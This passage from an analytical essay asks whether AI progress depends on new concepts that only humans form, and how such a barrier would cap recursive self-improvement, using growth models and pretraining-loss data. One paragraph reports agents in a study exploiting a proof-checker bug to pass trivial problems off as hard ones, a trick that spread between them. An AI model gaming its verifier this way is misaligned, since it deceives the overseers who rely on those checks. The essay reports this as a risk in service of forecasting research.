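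Much of the disagreement about small changes comes from the choice of starting point. If we start from an LSTM, the transformer accounts for most of the progress, but the NanoGPT contest began with a transformer, so all its gains had to come from other changes. Gundlach and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, a recent kind of transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. But relative to an ordinary transformer, its advantage stays at a factor of two, so its rate of improvement is zero.

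The 22,000 is also about 6.5 times their total. If small refinements and better data account for all of that gap, the transformer's share falls from 72% to about 59%. That is still a large share for one change, but it leaves considerable room for the incremental work that Genewein and colleagues emphasise.

### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, studied progress from 2019 to 2025, after the transformer was introduced. They took a published recipe for building models and a public collection of text from each year, and trained small models with combinations of the two. Replacing the oldest data with the newest gave a 12.0-fold gain, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together gave a 15-fold gain over six years, or about 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the two kinds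 of improvement overlapped.

The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were drawing on the whole web and training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. This work is valuable but mostly applies known ideas to a new problem. Patel and Han cite a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by training models on different data and comparing the results.

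The experiment may undervalue model research, as Patel and Han acknowledge. Many changes to models were useful because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from messier text.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge also attributes most of the progress to data, but sees signs that algorithms began to contribute more in 2025. One of his examples is Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Keller Jordan developed it during the NanoGPT contest by combining a standard method with a decades-old procedure for approximating certain matrices. A long series of small improvements can therefore produce a method that other researchers adopt, though most of Muon's parts were familiar too.

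### What was new in the transformer?

If the transformer accounts for most of the measured gain, it matters whether it was a new concept. Its central idea, attention, came from machine translation. In early 2014, translation networks encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers and produced the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. Later that year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave the network access to every word of the original throughout the translation, with more weight on the relevant words.

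Bahdanau and colleagues described their method as learning to align a sentence with its translation. Alignment, the matching of words in one language to words in another, had been part of statistical translation since about 1990. Alex Graves had also used a movable window over text in 2013, in a network that produced handwriting. Bahdanau and colleagues made alignment a general operation inside a translation network, which learned to align and translate at the same time.

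Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in 2017. In their version, each word produces three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The output for word *i* is a weighted average of the values of all the words,

outputᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of a key. A word's query matches some keys better than others, so the word takes most of its information from those. Nearly every part of this design had appeared before:

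| Part of the transformer | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Weights based on products of two lists | Translation, 2015 |
| Separate keys and values | Networks with a memory, 2016 |
| Attention between words of the same text | Reading and comparing sentences, 2016 |
| Shortcuts that carry signals past a layer | Image recognition, 2015 |
| Rescaling the signals within each layer | Recurrent networks, 2016 |

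The team added several smaller inventions, such as running multiple sets of attention weights in parallel. Its boldest step was removing recurrence, the word-by-word processing that translation networks had relied on. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors much better. In Boden's terms, the design combined familiar ideas and dropped a rule.

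A machine could have proposed dropping that rule, because removing components one at a time is a routine experiment. Recognising the value of the change would have been harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small test. An AI system with a small budget might have tried the change and rejected it.

There is a good case that attention is a new concept, because it became useful in image recognition and in predicting the shapes of proteins, neither of which played a part in its invention. But one could also call it a combination of older ideas, as with universal gravitation. If so, a machine that could only combine existing ideas could have found the most valuable change in the history of language models.

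### How often do human researchers form new concepts?

Ideas as useful as the attention mechanism are rare, and most successful human researchers never have one. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. Even if the field had produced a hundred such ideas in that time, that would be one for every 72,000 papers.

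Lu and colleagues also found that attention within the field has narrowed. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unequally papers used them, on a scale where 0 means every keyword is equally common. This figure had been flat for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%, and more than half of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI.

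They argue that each breakthrough first produces many new ideas and then uses them up, faster each time. The next breakthrough has to draw on ideas that the current one has not absorbed, so a field that converges completely may have little left to combine. Neural networks, for example, were a minority interest for decades.

There is better evidence for narrowing than for exhaustion. Lu and colleagues count an idea as new when a noun first appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. By this standard, "attention" was not a new idea in 2014 because the word was already common. The name of a popular product, however, could count as one. They get similar results with noun phrases, which would count "attention mechanism", but a phrase can still spread without adding a useful concept. They also caution that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion about language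 models.

Another measure gives a different timing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the words used in pairs of papers and finds that computer science has been narrowing almost linearly since well before 2022, with a slight slowdown since 2021. Physics and mathematics show no such change. The transformer may therefore have been part of a trend that had already begun.

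Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, studied 41 million papers from all fields. They found that papers combining distant areas of knowledge tended to extend dominant ideas, whereas papers that replaced a dominant idea tended to come from within the same topic. If this holds for AI research, a machine limited to recombination might find many new uses for the transformer but be less likely to find its successor. This is a correlation, though, and the papers that replaced dominant ideas may also have combined ideas from within one topic.

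The narrowing of AI research may have reduced the supply of new ideas, but it has not stopped progress so far. Nearly all of the advances in language models have come since 2017, which suggests that a field can make a lot of progress with one idea. Published papers also give an incomplete picture, because the leading companies now keep many of their methods secret.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

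In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which shows progress that such papers don't. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well each model, before the later stages of training, predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 47%.

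Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and partly to automation. It also says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. It doesn't describe the research, so outsiders can't tell whether it included a new concept.

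In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. By a rough calculation, this could explain a fall in loss of about the right size. If the largest training runs normally grow fourfold a year, catching up on two missed years takes 16 times as much computing. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, this would cut the removable part of the loss by about 23%. If between half and all of a loss of 0.9 is removable, the loss would fall by 0.10 to 0.21, compared with an actual fall of about 0.15. The exponent comes from much smaller models and different text, so the calculation shows only that a new concept isn't needed to explain the fall.

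The shape of the record also depends on how OpenAI measured progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly through reasoning and other later training. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, they are harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later acceleration look larger. But the change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain the drop in loss in 2026.

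Other companies have made similar progress. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same data, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so that part of the fall probably did not depend on an idea that only OpenAI had. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a loss curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought a research breakthrough might have started a recent speed-up at Anthropic but could not explain why it had lasted.

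Pachocki expects that AI could produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, partly because deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If he is right about those insights, many of the advances could be combinations of existing ideas that nobody had thought to try.

### A range for the share

By a rough estimate, new concepts contributed about 24% of the growth in effective computing power from 2012 to 2023, if the transformer counts entirely as a new concept and nothing else does. Gundlach and colleagues cite an increase in training computing of about seven orders of magnitude over that period, and by their own total, better methods added another 3.5. The transformer accounts for about 2.5 of these 10.5 orders of magnitude.

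The low end of the range is close to zero. It requires treating attention as a combination of alignment and weighted averages, both of which people already used. Another argument for the low end is that, without the transformer, a rival design might have provided much of the same benefit. Translation networks based on convolution, an older technique from image recognition, also avoided word-by-word processing in 2017, and researchers later found recurrent designs that can train in parallel.

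The high end is about 40%, because the transformer also made it practical to use much more computing power. An LSTM has to process text in order, which leaves much of a large cluster idle. If training compute had grown twofold a year after 2017 without the transformer, instead of about fourfold, it would have been almost two orders of magnitude smaller by 2023. Crediting this difference to the transformer raises its share to about 42%. The share could be higher still if reasoning models count as a new concept. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the early ones were worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, although reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning were older ideas.

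It seems most plausible that 10% to 25% of AI's progress has depended on new concepts. Attention has been useful in so many fields that it must account for some of the progress, but there are rival methods, so progress probably wouldn't have stopped without it. The share has probably been lower since 2019, because most of the measurable gains since then have come from more computing, better data and refinements of the transformer. It could rise again if those refinements run out, and Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures.

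## How much would the barrier slow recursive improvement, and what could get round it?

If 10% to 25% of AI's progress has depended on new concepts and only people can form them, AI could still speed up the rest of the work. How much this would speed up research overall depends on whether that other work has to wait for new concepts.

### One slow step in a fast cycle

Suppose AI research moves in 20-year cycles. The whole field spends one year finding a new concept and 19 years refining it, so concept formation takes 5% of the effort. AI then learns to do the refining 100 times as fast, but people still need a year to find the concept. The refining takes about ten weeks, the whole cycle takes 1.19 years, and research goes about 17 times as fast.

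In general, if a share *f* of the effort is concept formation and the rest runs *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However fast AI gets, the speed-up can never exceed 1/*f*.

| Share only people can do | Rest 100 times faster | Rest infinitely fast | Rest 100 times faster, people twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 29 |
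| 10% | 9.2 | 10 | 17 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 | 9.3 |
| 25% | 3.9 | 4 | 7.5 |

Making AI 1,000 times faster at the rest, instead of 100 times, would raise the first figure only from 17 to 19.6. Helping people form concepts twice as fast would instead raise it to 29.

The share of progress that came from new concepts isn't the same as the share of effort that went into finding them. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, but counting only them leaves out everyone who looked for a better design and failed. The share of effort could be well above 25% or well below 10%.

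The formula also assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over can switch to concept formation. If 5% of researchers form concepts and only one in ten of the others could usefully join them, the share of the field doing this work would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and the ceiling would be 2.9 instead of 20. If none of the others could do it, research that needed a fixed amount of concept work for every advance would not speed up at all.

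### Can more of the other work make up for missing concepts?

Refinement may not have to wait for new concepts. If a fifth of progress comes from new concepts and AI makes the other four fifths 100 times faster, total progress speeds up 80-fold, compared with 4.8-fold if refinement has to wait. This speedup can't last, because the possible refinements of an idea eventually run out. At 100 times the speed, the nine years of work since the transformer would have taken about five weeks.

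Most research probably lies between these extremes. The economist Benjamin Jones models it as a large number of tasks that people or machines can do, and combines the results with a kind of average in which the scarcest work counts most (Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*). A similar model by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a simple formula for the ceiling. With unlimited AI labour and a fixed number of people, research effort can rise at most by a factor of

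*f*^(−1/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* measures how well one kind of work can replace another. At *σ* = 0 it can't do so at all. As *σ* approaches 1, the ceiling disappears.

| How well tasks replace one another | Ceiling if people keep 5% | Ceiling if people keep 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*σ* = 0) | 20 | 5 |
| *σ* = 0.5 | 400 | 25 |
| *σ* = 0.61 | about 2,200 | 62 |

At *σ* = 0.5, the ceiling is 1/*f*². One factor of 1/*f* comes from people concentrating on the tasks that only they can do. The other comes from the averaging, since the automated tasks no longer slow the work.

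Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median close to 0.5, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. The field estimates came from comparing teams of people, so they may not apply to machines. But Jones points out that in a minute a computer can invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

With a value of 0.5, and assuming that machines already do half of all research tasks for a third of the budget, Jones calculates that AI would have to take over about half of the tasks people still do before progress could become ten times faster. If AI took over 80% of those tasks and machines also became ten times as productive, progress would be roughly ten times faster. Progress could therefore still speed up greatly even if a barrier left people with a fifth of their present tasks.

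Concept formation may be harder to replace than the average task, though. In the earlier search example, a program that lacked one useful symbol could make up for it by checking about six billion times as many candidates. If AI research is like this, the top row of the table is probably closer to the truth than the other two.

### Adding the feedback loop

So far, we have assumed that AI works at a fixed speed. In recursive improvement, better software makes automated researchers more capable, and they then improve the software further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this loop could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers.

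In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows. Progress holds steady if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

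Forethought summarises this with *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

To see what happens when people keep part of the work, let *A* be the quality of the software and *R* the research effort. In the standard economic model,

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ / *A*^β,

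where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, *R*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so *A* doubles λ/β times for each doubling of *R*. That ratio is *r*.

Now let AI do a share θ of the tasks. If *H* is the number of people and *C* the amount of computing, and the two kinds of work can partly replace each other, a common assumption is the Cobb–Douglas form:

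*R* = *H*^(1 − θ) × (*A* × *C*)^θ.

With *H* and *C* fixed, *R* rises in proportion to *A*^θ. Substituting this into the first equation makes the growth rate proportional to

*A*^(λθ − β).

The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves only if λθ > β, or equivalently *r*θ > 1. For *r* = 1.2, progress accelerates if the automated share is 95% (*r*θ = 1.14) but slows down if it is 80% (*r*θ = 0.96).

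The largest human share compatible with acceleration is therefore 1 − 1/*r*. Tadepalli collects published estimates of *r* and adds a new one, based mainly on the falling cost of running AI models.

| Basis of the estimate | *r* | Range | Largest human share that allows acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | none |
| Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7% |
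| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 17% |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 21% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 47% |

A human share of 10% to 25% would prevent acceleration under some of these estimates but not others. All of them come from a period when researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. Forethought estimates that *r* is between 1 and 4, but lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 when it assumes fixed computing power.

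Near the threshold, the difference between accelerating and slowing down is small at first. Suppose *r* is 1.2, no effort is duplicated, and the first doubling takes a month. With 95% automation, each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, and software becomes about 1,000 times better in 7 months. With 80% automation, each doubling takes 2% longer than the last, and the same improvement takes 11 months, which would still give people worried about the speed of AI progress little reason to feel safe.

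### If nothing can replace the concepts

The Cobb–Douglas form favours AI because it sets no ceiling on what automated work can achieve as long as people do their part. If each advance instead needs a fixed amount of human concept work, the loop starts normally and then reaches the 1/*f* ceiling.

Take *f* = 5% and *r* = 1.2 again, and assume that the first doubling of software quality takes one month and that AI labour is the scarce input at the start. Research effort rises in step with software quality until both reach 20 times their starting level, after about 3.6 months. After that, people are the scarce input, so research effort stays constant while improvements keep getting harder to find. Each doubling takes 78% longer than the one before, so the next four take about 0.9, 1.5, 2.8 and 4.9 months.

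Without the human share, the same equations would give infinite software quality after about nine months, whereas with it the software would be about 170 times better at that point. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an infinite result is a sign that a model will stop matching reality at some earlier time. The comparison still shows that a barrier of this kind would do little to prevent a rapid start but would later end the acceleration.

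Tadepalli treats automation as gradual, with the human share shrinking as AI improves. Acceleration then sustains itself only if AI gets cheaper to run fast enough and the human share shrinks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain quantities at random, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. A permanent barrier would stop the human share from shrinking, so the second condition would fail in every simulation. Even without a barrier, at least one condition failed in 51% of simulations, most often because AI did not get cheaper fast enough.

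Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether recursive improvement already sustains itself. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that, for improvement to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's staff reported a fourfold gain in output, which the economists doubt, but even that would be only about 9% per point. The economists expect the effect of each point to grow, so their result is a weaker guide to the next two years than to the past two.

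### Would improvement fall to the pace of physical experiments?

Genewein and colleagues propose a more specific limit, which they call the embodied bottleneck. They argue that new concepts are useful only once someone has tested them against physical reality. AI might propose a new law of physics in seconds, but chemical reactions take time, heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism accurately enough to skip the experiment. If the abstraction barrier is a critical limit, they write, it would introduce a "physical, linear slowdown" into recursive improvement, and intelligence might then grow only as fast as empirical science.

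The argument is much stronger for chips and robots than for AI software. Bahdanau and colleagues tested attention by translating sentences, and the transformer's designers tested the transformer in the same way. Neither group needed a laboratory, because an AI model is a digital object and running it on a computer is a real experiment, whereas running a simulated cell is not an experiment on a real cell. Genewein and colleagues partly accept this, since their sentence about physical delays refers to loops that improve hardware.

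Slow experiments would not make growth linear either. Ord shows that the key factor is the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. If every round includes an experiment that takes a month, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, no matter how much each round achieves. But if each month's experiment leads to a doubling, the system still improves about 4,000-fold in a year. Growth would be linear only if every experiment added the same amount, and Genewein and colleagues give no reason to expect that.

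Computing for experiments will probably limit software progress before the abstraction barrier does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists experiments, along with training data, among the limits that may slow software progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra research labour can replace this computing, but their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

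The time spent waiting for experiments could make the abstraction barrier almost irrelevant. Suppose that this waiting takes 30% of research time (an illustrative figure), that forming concepts takes 5%, and that AI does the remaining 65% 100 times as fast. Research would then go 2.8 times as fast overall. If AI could also form the concepts 100 times as fast, the overall speedup would rise only to 3.3 times.

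Forethought describes several ways to get more out of the same computers:

- Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so researchers can run more of them.
- AI researchers with plenty of time to think could find bugs before a run starts, choose more informative experiments and stop hopeless ones early.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.

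Small tests work better for refinements than for new concepts. They would have undervalued the transformer, for example. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing available for training. Software progress would then stall until someone built more chips, so it would depend on the pace of physical work.

Training time is a similar constraint. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that many calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more computers allow more runs but don't make each run much shorter (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). Developers can shorten runs by giving up some of the gains from better algorithms. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency allows a training run that takes a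 third of the time and still has ten times the effective size.

The embodied bottleneck is a serious constraint for chips. A factory takes roughly three months to turn a blank wafer into advanced processors, and building the factory takes years. An AI system could improve a chip's layout in simulation, but a new kind of transistor needs physical tests. Robots also have to practise on real objects, at least where simulators are inaccurate. Even so, the world's computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, mostly because companies make and buy more chips, which doesn't require a new concept.

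### People supply the concepts, and AI develops them

The simplest way round the barrier is the division of labour that the first formula describes. Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a similar division.

AI could also speed up the human share of the research without forming any concepts itself. It could collect results that existing ideas explain badly, or test a researcher's half-formed idea on hundreds of problems overnight. Fast testing would be especially valuable because so many ideas fail. A researcher who learns within a day that a concept doesn't work can try far more concepts than one who learns it after six months.

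People would also have to understand AI's results well enough to see where a new concept is needed. The first version of the Riemann proof was almost no help to mathematicians with this. So AI systems that explained their results clearly might speed up research more than systems that only produced more results.

Progress would probably come in bursts. A new concept would make many refinements possible, AI would work through them in weeks or months, and progress would slow until people found the next concept. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern when AI can improve only one part of a system. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. The total cost falls quickly at first, but even if AI makes that process free, training still costs half as much as before.

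### Large groups of AI systems

Genewein and colleagues suggest using large groups of AI systems, which would be easy to assemble. A company could run twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, whereas training that many people would take years.

Running many copies of a model helps if finding a concept is mainly a matter of luck and effort. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of finding the concept a problem needs, at least one of 1,000 copies will almost certainly find it. But copies of one model share the same training and may share the same blind spots. Suppose 90% of problems need a concept that no copy can find, and each copy has a 10% chance of finding the concept needed for each of the rest. A single copy still succeeds 1% of the time on average, but no number of copies can solve more than 10% of the problems.

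Trammell thinks correlated biases among copies of a model are a severe limitation at present. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He doesn't measure the correlation. In *IdeaTaste*, the match with human ideas levelled off as models wrote more proposals. A shared blind spot could explain this, but so could other causes.

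He also expects the problem to be fixable, because neural networks are easier to change than brains. Developers could train copies on different data, reward them for disagreeing, or let them learn from separate experiences for months. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in AI groups is often superficial today, with one general model playing several roles under different instructions. If real diversity helps, a thousand different models might find concepts that a million copies of the best one would miss. But training them would use computing power that could otherwise go to experiments.

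A diverse group would still have to divide up the work, and Trammell argues that most growth models ignore this. They assume that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast at any moment. In his model, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on a separate technology for dividing tasks and for sharing and combining results. If this technology improves as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models' conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may come later, or automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

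He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. A similar test for the abstraction barrier could compare identical copies of a model with a group of varied models that uses the same amount of computing. If the varied group solved problems that no number of copies could solve, shared blind spots would be part of the reason the copies failed.

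Groups of AI systems would probably bring gains soonest where the work divides easily. Thousands of systems can try different settings for a training run at once, but most of them would have nothing to do for much of the time if a theory took ten years of steps that each depend on the one before.

### Learning from experiments instead of human writing

Genewein and colleagues propose getting round the barrier with interactive learning, which worked for AlphaZero and for the system that discovered a new learning rule. The remaining difficulty is applying it to research questions, where experience takes a lot of resources to gather and there may be no score.

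Simulations are easy to run, but a simulator contains only what its designers put into it. A system that learned physics from a simulator based on Newton's laws could form useful concepts of its own, but it couldn't find out that Mercury's orbit departs from those laws. It would need real observations for that, and the embodied bottleneck applies to those.

AI research largely avoids this problem. A system that trains thousands of small neural networks gets real data about neural networks, such as how their errors fall and what happens when a component is missing, without anyone having to describe the results in human terms first. If interaction is the way past the barrier, AI research should be among the first fields where it works, ahead of physics and biology.

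The gains would be largest where a verifier can quickly check the result. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run, which is easy to test, than with new architectures, which are expensive to test. They think easily checked work, including much of mathematics and programming, is more likely to accelerate in the near term than the economy as a whole.

A system that learns from a score may also learn to cheat. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If the verifier is weak, more search can produce better ways to cheat rather than better concepts, and researchers may need time to notice.

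### Removing the barrier by AI research

AI might also help to build successors that don't have the barrier, depending on what causes it. If the cause is that models learn mostly from human writing, the solution may be a new combination of existing methods, such as reinforcement learning, self-play and programs like DreamCoder that build their own vocabulary. An AI system that could only recombine existing ideas could in principle find that combination.

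Cunningham and colleagues mention one such route. A system that was good only at raising benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and to keep learning while in use. Progress that had been confined to easily checked tasks could then spread to others. They don't estimate how likely this is.

If removing the barrier requires a new concept, people would have to supply it, but only once. With AI doing most of the other work, many more people could look for it. Companies would have a strong reason to pay them, since the more the barrier slows research, the more a company gains by removing it. For example, if concept formation takes 20% of the effort and everything else runs 100 times faster, removing the barrier would raise the overall speed-up from 4.8 times to 100 times, provided that nothing else held research back.

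Progress might then be moderately fast for several years before suddenly becoming much faster. During those years, researchers could accurately measure the human share, find it stable and reasonably conclude that recursive improvement had a low ceiling. But measurements of the AI systems they had tested would be weak evidence about a successor that learned differently.
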